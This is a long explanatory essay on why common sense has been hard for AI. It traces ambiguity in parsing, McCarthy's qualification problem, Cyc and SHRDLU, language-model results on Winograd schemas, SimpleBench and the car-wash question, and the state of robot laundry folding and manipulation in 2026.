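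Ordinary requests can be nearly as ambiguous as an artificial string of nine phrases. Church and Patil ran their parser on about 500 sentences typed by businessmen who thought a computer was answering them, though it was a person in another room. Almost 2% of the sentences had 300 or more possible structures. The most ambiguous, a request for "the total costs related to each product", had 958.

Church and Patil's method counts a sentence's possible readings by looking the number up in a table, in time proportional to the sentence's length, without building each structure separately. But they pointed out that it wasn't clear what a program should do with a list of readings once it had one. Grammar offers no way to choose among them. In the lecture notes *CMPT-882*, Sarkar contrasts "I bought the shirt with pockets" with "I washed the shirt with soap". The word order is the same, but "with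 pockets" describes the shirt and "with soap" describes the washing. To attach such phrases correctly, as Hirst (1988) put it, a parser "must call on semantic knowledge", which here includes knowing that shirts can have pockets and that soap is used for washing.

### Why writing the knowledge down was so hard

The obvious remedy was to give the program the missing facts as rules. One obstacle, called the qualification problem, is that nobody can list every condition that a rule about the real world depends on. *Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. Anyone can think of further conditions, and a program that had to confirm them all could almost never use the rule.

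McCarthy imagined giving someone the old puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a two-seat boat. The solver suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since nobody said there wasn't one. When shown the proper solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it, and nothing in the puzzle's wording proves him wrong.

McCarthy proposed writing the rule as "a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it", which removes the endless list of conditions. The program assumes that nothing prevents the crossing except what follows from the facts it has. If it then learns of a leak, it has to withdraw its plan, whereas in ordinary logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. McCarthy acknowledged that the program's conclusion is correct only if it has taken all the relevant facts into account. Everyone agrees that a puzzle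 leaves none out, but he wrote that beside a real river the conclusion would be only a hypothesis.

Everyday rules also have exceptions. *CYC* (Lenat 1995) gives the rule that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, which fails during heart surgery and in total darkness. A related problem is how general to make a rule. Davis and Marcus suggest that a program might explain why a pin leaves a hole in a carrot by using a rule about pushing sharp objects into things. The programmer must then decide whether the rule also covers a spade in the ground, a finger through a knitted mitten, or a pin in water, where the hole fills at once. Davis and Marcus later wrote a 39-page journal article with Noah Frazier-Logue about a single everyday topic, containers and their contents. Its abstract, in Davis's *Paper Abstracts*, describes the resulting knowledge base as "preliminary".

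A larger collection of rules is also harder to search, which defeated the theorem-proving programs of the late 1960s. Suppose an answer depends on putting three facts together, and the program tries every possible sequence of three. With 100 facts there are 100³, or a million, sequences. With a million facts there are 10¹⁸. Each further fact in the chain then multiplies the work by a million, so a computer a thousand times faster couldn't handle a chain even one fact longer in the same time. To avoid this blind search, someone has to tell the program which facts are relevant to which questions, and that knowledge is much of what we call common sense.

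No one can store every conclusion in advance either, as Bar-Hillel had pointed out. To cover about a thousand occupations, Lenat's team would have needed a million statements such as "Doctors are rarely plumbers." Instead, they entered about a thousand statements such as "Surgeons are doctors" and one general rule that occupations are otherwise more or less unrelated, and left the program to infer the rest.

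### SHRDLU and Cyc

SHRDLU largely escaped these problems because its world was tiny. Winograd (1973) limited its subject to a toy robot with a simple arm, a table, some blocks and a box. A person typed instructions and questions in English, and the program stacked the blocks, answered questions about where they were and what had happened earlier, and could explain its reasoning to a limited extent. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* reports that SHRDLU resolved ambiguities by combining a complete grammatical analysis with information about the conversation and the world.

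In such a setting even the kitchen sentence is manageable. If there is no block in the box at the moment, a program with a full record of the scene can drop every reading that requires one. One of McCarthy's examples is a program that has been told about blocks A, B and C and concludes that there are no others. That kind of guess was safe on SHRDLU's table because Winograd had decided what was there. The physical side was just as easy because a computer simulated both the arm and its surroundings, as *SHRDLU the Robot* explains. No block could slip out of the gripper unless someone had programmed it to. Winograd's sentence about the councillors was far beyond SHRDLU, which had no information about permits or violence.

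Doug Lenat began Cyc in 1984 as an attempt to do without the closed world. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules, broke down on problems their builders hadn't foreseen because they had no general knowledge to fall back on. They planned to build a large base of such knowledge over the coming decade. They expected new entries to become easier to add as it grew, because there would nearly always be something similar to copy and edit. Davis and Marcus report that the original method was to encode 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, together with everything a reader must already know to understand them.

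Lenat later said the aim was to write a million axioms (basic facts and rules) by hand. He thought that would be enough for the program to start acquiring knowledge by reading and machine learning in the mid-1990s. *Cyc*, the team's progress report after five years, gave an intended size of about 100 million axioms, presumably including many that the program was to collect for itself.

The first stage went roughly to plan. By 1995 the team had put in a person-century of work and entered about a million axioms, using some 100,000 concepts. In 1970 Minsky and Papert had thought a million statements would be more than sufficient, although they didn't necessarily have Cyc's million in mind. The team kept adding more, and by 2017 Cyc held about 24.5 million rules and assertions, largely written by hand, after well over 1,000 person-years of effort.

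It is hard to say what Cyc achieved, because by 2015 nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it and there were few published examples of it reasoning with common sense. Davis and Marcus list some reported successes, including in question answering and intelligence analysis. The goal of 400 articles seems to have been quietly dropped. Most of the two million facts in the 2012 public version stated that one thing is a kind of another. One outside group reported that the research version had more than 20,000 contexts, nested up to 50 levels deep, and was very difficult to use. This is a disappointing record for such a large project, but without an evaluation we can't tell from it how far hand-written knowledge could have gone.

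### Knowledge, relevance and "AI-complete"

Logical inference was rarely the main obstacle. In another of Davis's examples, a passenger demands smaller buses with more seats and more room. Davis presumed that the theorem provers of 2011 could prove that these demands conflict once he had written the necessary axioms, but arriving at those axioms was the laborious part. Lenat's team even gave up completeness, the guarantee of finding every conclusion that follows from the facts, so that Cyc could express more and run faster.

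Lenat thought that working out who "they" refers to in a sentence about police and demonstrators went "from impossible to trivial" once one knew a few things about them. Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, argue that knowledge is not enough. By 2019 Cyc had more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules as well as its millions of facts, and they still saw no sign of general common sense. They call such a system a "fancy calculator" because a person chooses the question and decides what to do with the answer. They think it lacks the ability to pick the right piece of knowledge at the right time and to give up on one that isn't helping. They were calling for a new research programme and had reason to stress the gap. Still, their point fits Lenat's example, because a person who finds the sentence trivial already has the few relevant facts in mind, whereas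 a program has to find them among millions.

Researchers called problems like this "AI-complete", meaning that only a machine with general, human-level intelligence could solve them. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete", a class of problems in computing theory. Besides language, the problems described this way usually included computer vision and coping with unexpected events. In his 1987 dissertation, Erik Mueller made the strong claim that if we could solve any one AI problem, we could solve all the others. If he was right, building a machine that understood ambiguous sentences would let us solve much of robotics too, and the last step of no_op's argument would need no further support.

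But nobody has ever proved it. Proving that a problem is NP-complete requires defining it exactly and showing that an efficient procedure can translate every problem in the class NP into it. Nobody has defined understanding a story, or coping with a slippery pan, precisely enough to attempt that.

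## How language models resolve ambiguity, and how reliably

The third step in No_op's argument is that language models can now do commonsense reasoning over ambiguous language. Developers train these models to predict text, and whatever a model learns about trophies, suitcases or angry demonstrators comes from that training. Cyc's builders instead typed in common sense one fact at a time.

### What prediction requires

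A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (Most models use pieces of words, but whole words make the examples simpler.) Training adjusts the network to make the word that actually followed slightly more probable. The penalty for each word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

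Take Winograd's councillors, who refused the demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Suppose the text goes on, "When a reporter asked what they were afraid of, the", and the next word is "councillors". Call it reading A if the councillors were afraid and reading B if the demonstrators were. Then

P(councillors) = P(A) × P(councillors | A) + P(B) × P(councillors | B).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "councillors" has a probability of 0.6 under A and 0.02 under B. A model that weights the readings equally assigns it a probability of 0.31, for a penalty of 1.17. One that gives A a weight of 95% assigns it 0.571, for a penalty of 0.56, less than half as much. To predict well, the network has to produce probabilities much like these, though it need not store the two readings separately. Information about how councils and demonstrators usually behave helps it predict these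 probabilities.

This partly answers Bar-Hillel. He was right that the text a machine is translating doesn't give the sizes of pens and boxes, but that information is scattered, often indirectly, across the billions of other sentences a language model learns from, so nobody had to write the encyclopedia he thought impossible.

However, training rewards anything that helps predict the next word, including word associations. A model may also give a sentence a low probability for several reasons. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that language model predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. For example, a suitcase cannot be too big to hold a trophy, while a council that advocates violence is only unlikely, but a model may treat the two cases similarly.

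### Comparing two completions

Researchers can find out which reading a model favours without asking it a question. They replace the pronoun with each candidate in turn and compare how probable the rest of the sentence is. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, credit this method to Trinh and Le (2018). With invented probabilities, the trophy sentence might come out like this:

| Text so far | "is" | "too" | "big" | Product |
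|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy … | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase … | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

The trophy scores more than seven times as high as the suitcase. If the last word is "small", a model with the relevant knowledge should give it a low probability after "the trophy" and a high one after "the suitcase", so the answer changes to the suitcase. The comparison leaves out the probability of the candidate itself, because including it would favor the more common noun. In practice, researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities.

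Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. The network represents each word as a long list of numbers. At each of many layers, attention calculates how relevant the other available words are to a given word and mixes information from the most relevant ones into that word's list. "Bank" therefore ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "loan". *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) describes this as using context to resolve ambiguity, first in single words and then in larger and larger units of text. In its experiments, adding artificial ambiguous words generally did not hurt the models' performance, though the models got worse at producing such words as the ambiguity increased.

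In a model that predicts the next word, attention can use only the current word and those before it. When the network processes "it" in the trophy sentence, it has not yet reached "big", so it can resolve the pronoun only at "big" or later. Attention combines information from the pronoun, the nouns and the adjective, but the network's information about sizes is stored in the numbers adjusted during training.

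A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with another question, because that is a plausible continuation. Developers therefore train it further on examples of people's instructions and good responses. Many also train it to write out its reasoning before it answers, and reward it for correct answers. Writing out the reasoning lets the model state a fact that the question left out, which matters a great deal for trick questions.

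### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The only contest for solving Winograd schemas took place at an AI conference in 2016. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that six systems entered. The organisers began with 60 pronoun problems collected from existing texts, which were easier to find than schemas were to write. In a typical problem, from *Little Women*, Mrs March gives a mother tea and gruel while "she" dresses the baby as tenderly as if it were her own, and the system must decide who "she" is. The best system scored 58%. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge that covered only the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

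Two years later little had changed. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the full collection of schemas, 57.1%, to 2018. In May 2019, Kocijan and others reached 72.5% with a pretrained language model, and in November another team reached 90.1%. People score about 95%. The November team started with an existing model, RoBERTa, and trained it further on pronoun problems. RoBERTa had already learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides.

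Almost nobody took this as proof of common sense. Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped create the challenge and later co-wrote the account of its defeat, concluded that solving schemas was no substitute for commonsense reasoning. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the contest would attract clever tricks for one narrow problem. Some of the schemas were also flawed. In one, Joe has sold his house and bought a new one, and he will be moving out of "it" on Thursday. A program can solve this from word statistics, because people write "moving out of his old house" far more often than "moving out of his new house". Other researchers found 37 such items among the standard 273.

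Those 37 items can't explain the result, though. A program that got all of them right by association and guessed the other 236 would score about (37 + 118) ÷ 273 = 57%. To reach 90.1%, RoBERTa had to get at least 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%. If it used shortcuts, they were subtler than associating one phrase with another. Kocijan and colleagues cite work by Elazar and others, who attributed the high scores to lenient scoring, remaining flaws in the schemas and leakage from the training data, and found much lower scores after correcting for them. According to Gevers and colleagues, RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains 58% of the original schemas, so a recent model's high score on them means very little.

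### WinoGrande and rewritten sentences

In 2019, a team led by Keisuke Sakaguchi introduced WinoGrande, a test designed to remove the shortcuts. Online workers wrote roughly 44,000 sentences, each with a blank and two candidates to fill it. An algorithm then discarded sentences that simple statistical classifiers could solve too easily. People scored 94%, while the best model scored 79.1%, well below the 90% that models scored on the original schemas. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 87.5%.

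Making the test larger lowered its quality. Some WinoGrande sentences have no twin with the opposite answer, and Kocijan and colleagues consider many of the sentences flawed. Gevers and colleagues removed 82 of the 1,267 they examined (6%) for bad grammar or other defects. People get about the same share wrong, so the test is of little use for judging models that score in the nineties.

Gevers and colleagues also reworded the sentences so that the blank came at the end. A model that understands a sentence should do about as well on a paraphrase, but every model they tested did worse. Llama 2 70B, for example, fell from 78% to 70%. Memorisation explains little of the drop, since very few of the sentences appear in training data. Some of the drop may come from a change in scoring, though. With no words after the blank, the comparison has to use the probabilities of the candidate nouns themselves,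 which again favours the more common noun. The developers of Gemma 2 27B reported 83.7% on the original sentences, but Gevers and colleagues measured 66%, a gap larger than the effect of rewording. The models are also old; the newest dates from 2024.

A November 2026 experiment is better evidence that benchmarks contain cues. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) asked models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They removed all the nouns, which ought to make most such questions unanswerable. They wrote 368 new items that no model could have seen, some in the style of MNLI, a popular benchmark for this task, and some without its typical cues. Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items. A model that gets such items right may be relying partly on how people write test questions. In their tests on existing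 benchmarks, the only exception to the general pattern was a model that reasons before answering.

### When a sentence really is ambiguous

Unlike Winograd schemas, many ordinary sentences have no single correct reading, and a sensible reader notices this. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on such sentences with AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 examples annotated by linguists. Human judges accepted only 32% of the meanings GPT-4 wrote out for ambiguous sentences, compared with 90% of the linguists'.

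Later models are much better at choosing a meaning than at detecting ambiguity. *Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) used 1,930 sentences, half of which suggest which person a pronoun refers to. "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question" suggests Matthew, while "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon" could be about either woman. On the clearer sentences, GPT-4o's answers matched the intended reading 80% of the time, counting "probably" as a match, against 77% for people. But people's pattern of answers differed greatly between the two kinds of sentence, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. With other prompts, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 could do well at choosing a meaning or at detecting ambiguity, but not at both at once.

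*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar weakness in newer models, including GPT-5.1. The researchers planted three ambiguities in each business problem and told the models to find exactly three. The models handled contradictions and unclear definitions well but were less reliable with vague wording and missing context. GPT-5.1 was several generations old by late 2026, so current models may do better.

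This weakness counts against no_op's argument but doesn't refute it. Common sense about an unclear request includes knowing when to ask what the speaker meant, which is harder than resolving a pronoun that every reader interprets the same way.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a set of short trick questions about space, time and social situations. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The best model SimpleBench mentioned when the benchmark was new, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4% in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 81.9% in 2026. On 8 September 2026, the leaderboard recorded in Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) had Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, both above the human average.

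The human average is rough because it is based on only 225 answers, 25 from each of nine people. Chance alone gives it a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, before allowing for differences between people. The best models have therefore reached the human level on this test, but their three-point lead is too small to show that they have surpassed people. Two years earlier, the best models scored half as much as people.

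### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, social media users began sharing a question for chatbots: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? Many chatbots recommended walking because the distance was short, overlooking that the car has to be there. Wunderlich put the question to 53 models, ten times each, for the software company Opper (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered "drive" every time. GPT-5 did so seven times, and 33 models never did. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

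Of 10,000 people asked the same question, 71.5% said "drive". The best models of early 2026 were more reliable than the average respondent, though respondents only had to press one of two buttons and had little reason to think hard. Most models were far worse than people, and some right answers came with bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving because walkers burn calories and producing food causes pollution. When Wunderlich repeated the question, Sonar gave the same argument but recommended walking.

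Several experiments suggest that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to use it. In Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 never got the answer right in twenty attempts. Instructing it to set out the situation and the task before answering raised its success rate to 85%, while giving it details about the user, including where the car was parked, raised it only to 30%. However, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same instruction gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a perfect score over 100 attempts when used on its own, but between 0% and 30% when it was part of a long prompt of the sort companies use in their products.

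In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" in seven models whose internals are public, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They tested the car wash and a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is close. The preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way in both cases, although distance should make no difference for the car wash if a model has understood that the car must be there. The need for the car only shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount. In six of the seven models, this shift was too small to change the answer at short range, and the answer became "drive" only at a distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly mainly because it had little preference for walking to begin with.

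A model that has learned to be cautious will pass any test in which caution is always right. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a tiny edit. For instance, replacing a couch with a lamp removes the need for the more laborious option, because a person can carry a lamp. The table gives the percentage of answers that chose the laborious option in each version, and the difference between the two.

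| | When necessary | When unnecessary | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 41 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a hidden requirement, but it often acted on requirements that didn't exist. One of the ten models matched the human raters. The raters' own score is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which the raters had agreed.

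The paired design also gives reason to doubt some apparent fixes. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on a separate set of questions but did not help it tell the two versions of a scenario apart. The prompt had probably made the model more cautious.

Wu, Xue and colleagues published a still harsher test, SaliTrap, in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026). Its 1,145 questions ask for a calculation or plan based on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. These scores are a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting the questions until a strong model failed them. Their more useful finding is that models often stated the relevant fact correctly when asked directly. Some pointed out the problem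 and then did the calculation anyway. Wu and colleagues report that a short additional prompt closes much of the gap, but because every SaliTrap question contains a trap, the test can't show whether the prompt improves models' judgement or just makes them more suspicious of questions in general.

Brachman and Levesque found that Cyc was poor at bringing up the right piece of knowledge at the right time. Language models do this far better, but it is still where they most often go wrong.

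### Marcus and Davis's objection

In an essay on Marcus's newsletter, Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus don't expect training on more text ever to produce dependable common sense (Marcus, in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*). In 2020 they had found that GPT-3 often made ludicrous mistakes about the physical world. They accept that newer models no longer make those mistakes, but Davis found others in an OpenAI model, whose answers had an astronaut on the far side of the moon seeing the Earth and confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing. Any single example can be fixed, they write, but "examples keep rolling in because no robust solution has been found". They think AI needs methods that reason explicitly about objects that occupy space and persist through time.

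Models keep solving the examples that Marcus and Davis publish, as their opponents usually point out and the two concede. This doesn't show that models are becoming more reliable, because a developer could correct each published mistake without making the model any better at the next one. New mistakes don't show that models have stopped improving either, because critics can draw on millions of chatbot users and will find failures even if they become very rare. The two sides disagree about how often a model fails on simple questions that nobody has asked it before, and whether that rate is falling.

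Results on SimpleBench suggest that the error rate is falling fast, at least for trick questions in text. The best recent evidence is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google released on 24 November 2026. It consists of new questions of the same types as mistakes that had gone viral, and includes only those that any of five models from earlier in the year had got wrong at least once. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Because the questions were new, these scores are hard to explain if developers have merely patched old examples.

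### Average success and reliability

The same exam also supports part of Marcus and Davis's complaint. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants, and the strictest score counts a family only if the model gets every variant right on every attempt. The top five models averaged 85.8% by this measure. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 92.4%. The top five could solve every family when given several attempts, so they were capable of answering correctly but did not do so consistently.

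Some drop in scores is inevitable when a test requires many right answers in a row. With four attempts at each of four variants, a model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random would get all sixteen right in 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of families. The leading models did much better than that, which means that their mistakes cluster in a minority of families. A user can rely on such a model for most simple questions but can't easily tell in advance which ones it is likely to get wrong.

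No_op's third step therefore holds for text if it means that language models usually apply common sense about as well as people do, but not if it means that they do so dependably. The weaker version is enough for an argument about whether computing power has solved a hard problem. A machine that has to act on its answers thousands of times a day would need the stronger one.

### Physical common sense in words and in pictures

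Written questions about the physical world aren't especially hard for language models. When Gevers and colleagues sorted WinoGrande by the knowledge each sentence requires, Llama 2 70B got 73% of the reworded physical items right and 68% of the social ones. One exception is questions that require an object to be in a particular place, as with the car wash. On Li and colleagues' broader set of questions, models averaged 61.5% when the hidden condition was of this type and between 82% and 93% for the other types.

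In Humanity's First Exam, visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues also let the models reason for longer, but this helped much less with visual errors than with errors on text and symbols.

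## What makes physical skill hard, and what robots can do in 2026

A language model can explain how to fold a T-shirt, but a robot that folds one has to run a control loop, a short cycle that repeats many times a second. In each cycle, the robot senses the shirt, estimates its state, chooses a movement, touches the cloth, and corrects for whatever the touch changed.

### A T-shirt in the control loop

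The first difficulty is sensing. Figure's humanoid robot, described in *Introducing Helix 02*, takes in images from cameras in its head and palms, readings from touch sensors in its fingertips, and the positions of its own joints. But a T-shirt in a laundry basket hides most of its surface inside its own folds. No camera can show where the second sleeve is, whereas a person would feel for it. The human hand has roughly 17,000 touch sensors, according to Newman's *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026). Some companies have fit thousands of sensors into a robot's fingertip, but none has made sensors that small durable enough for heavy use.

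Physical Intelligence doesn't use force sensors. In the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explains that the company puts cameras on the robot's wrists, close to the fingers. When the gripper closes, its rubber fingers and the object both deform, and the network can infer the forces from the camera images. Holson had expected turning a key or spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, and was surprised that more demonstrations were enough. The method presumably works less well inside a pocket or a sleeve, where the fingers are hidden from the camera.

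Estimating the shirt's state is harder than estimating a mug's. Six numbers describe a mug's position and orientation, three for each. A shirt has no fixed shape, so even a coarse description, a grid of 20 by 20 points, takes 400 × 3 = 1,200 numbers, and the robot can't see most of those points. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* calls explicit models of soft objects brittle and unreliable. Figure's network instead goes straight from camera images to motor commands. It learned to trace a towel's edge with a thumb, pinch the corners and untangle the cloth before folding. But engineers have no separate estimate of the cloth's state to inspect when a fold goes wrong.

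The robot then has to choose a movement quickly. Figure's *Helix* describes using two networks, a slower one that interprets the scene and the goal, and a faster one that issues movements 200 times a second. Delay matters because the hand and the cloth keep moving. If a hand travels at half a metre per second and the robot acts on an image a tenth of a second old, the hand is already 5 centimetres from where the image shows it. Moving faster increases this error and, according to the robotics company Generalist, also blurs images, changes friction and leaves the network less time to compute. Running the network on a distant server can add further delay. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) reports that most of the applications in its early trials ran this way, and that some had connection problems.

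Handling objects takes more precision than moving around. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) points out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass. Handling an object can also change its shape. Pulling one corner of a shirt drags the rest along, and how far depends on the fabric and the table. The newsletter Understanding AI describes predicting how the outside world will react to an action as a key challenge in robotics, and says that dancing is simpler in this respect. A dancing robot has to deal with its own body and a floor, so a video of one is little evidence that robots can do laundry. Brooks notes that Heinrich Ernst already found it very hard to get a robot to handle objects in 1961.

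Finally, the robot has to correct its mistakes. If its fingers close on two layers of cloth when it needed one, it must detect the error, let go and try again. Correction becomes more important as rubber fingertips wear smooth and gears loosen, because the same command then produces a slightly different movement from the one the network learned. The robot can compensate only for differences its sensors detect.

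### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the whole task. If the failures are independent, the probability of finishing is *pⁿ*. For a hundred steps at 99% each,

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To finish 99% of the time, the robot would need to succeed at each step about 99.99% of the time.

Real robots don't fit these assumptions exactly. Failures cluster on awkward garments, for one thing, and many failures are repairable. Suppose the robot notices each failed step and can try once more with the same chance of success. A step now fails only if both attempts do, with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the probability of finishing becomes

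0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

A single retry has raised the success rate from 37% to 99%. But a retry helps only if the first failure leaves things as they were and the second attempt doesn't fail for the same reason. A dropped sock usually meets these conditions, but cooking often doesn't because, as Rivière and Denain observe, its timing makes errors unrecoverable.

Training robots to copy people creates a further problem. In Scientific American, Holson describes the usual method, in which somebody teleoperates a robot through the task hundreds of times and a network learns to do what the operator did. The result is a policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into movements. A skilled operator rarely crumples the shirt, so the recordings contain few crumpled shirts. When the policy makes a mistake, the robot ends up in a situation that was rare in training, so another mistake becomes more likely.

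Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let ε be the chance per step that the policy departs from what the operator would do, measured in the situations that the operator's own actions lead to, and let the task last *T* steps. In the worst case the first mistake spoils that step and every later one. A mistake at the first step then costs *T* steps, a mistake at the second costs *T* − 1, and so on. Since the first mistake comes at any given step with a probability of at most ε, the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

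ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε × *T*(*T* + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.001, this gives about 5 spoiled steps in a 100-step task and about 20 in a 200-step task. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the expected number of spoiled steps. Ross and Bagnell's bound, ε*T*², also quadruples.

This is an upper limit on the damage, and a policy that can recover does much better. If each mistake spoils at most three steps before the policy gets back on track, the expected number of spoiled steps is roughly 3ε*T*. That is 0.3 in a task of 100 steps and 0.6 in a task of 200, so the damage grows only in proportion to the task's length.

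But a policy still has to learn how to recover from mistakes. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed letting the policy act for itself while an expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into, so that its mistakes become training examples. Robotics companies now do something similar, less formally. Physical Intelligence says that its partners' robots failed in quite different ways, for example on an inside-out garment or an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop. Developers addressed each problem in much the same way, by recording demonstrations, training a model, testing it on the robot, and using the failures to decide what to record next.

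### Fourteen tasks in Epoch AI's survey

Demonstration videos are a poor guide to how well this works. Newman warns that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a room arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't handle. He thinks public competitions such as the World Humanoid Robot Games, held in August 2026, are harder to cherry-pick. The few videos of the games he had watched showed impressive feats and many spectacular failures, but the events didn't test many of the abilities a useful robot would need.

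The survey by Rivière and Denain, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, is more systematic. For each of 14 tasks, they graded the readiness of the best autonomous robot they could find, whatever its shape. They excluded robots that follow a script or rely on teleoperation.

| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
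| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots work in the real world in a few places or roles | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
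| Production deployment | Robots are in commercial use and have proved their economic value | Picking varied items in warehouses; inspecting things underwater |

By 2026, robots were much further along at navigation than at handling objects, although Moravec's paradox groups perception and movement together as hard for machines. All three navigation tasks had reached real-world use. Of the 11 tasks that consist mainly of handling objects, only warehouse picking had, and companies can design warehouses around the robot. Rivière and Denain attribute the gap mostly to how forgiving navigation is. Small position errors rarely matter, there are no contact forces to manage, and what a robot learns in simulation transfers more reliably to the real world.

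Their main finding is that useful products differ from demonstrations in whether their skills transfer to new situations. Most of the robots they examined had received extra training for one task in one setting. Physical Intelligence's robot, for instance, turned a key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. Laundry and tidying were exceptions. The company's models could fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and tidy homes that were not in the training data. But nobody had tested harder variations of household tasks, such as dried food on a plate or a nearly full dishwasher.

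In laundry folding, too, a robot's reliability depends heavily on the range of items it has to handle. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, and 99.4% of the folds succeeded. Physical Intelligence reported success rates of 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder garments such as jeans. With an inside-out T-shirt, the Physical Intelligence robot took about twenty times as long as a person does.

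Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Longer hours only partly make up for the slower pace, since 20 hours of robot work equal less than 7 hours of human work at a third of human speed, and 2 hours at a tenth. Their argument is more convincing for the home, where a robot can fold laundry slowly while its owner is out.

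### The Robot Olympics and GEN-1

In September 2025 Holson published 15 household challenges for robots, which he demonstrated himself. They were divided into five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15.

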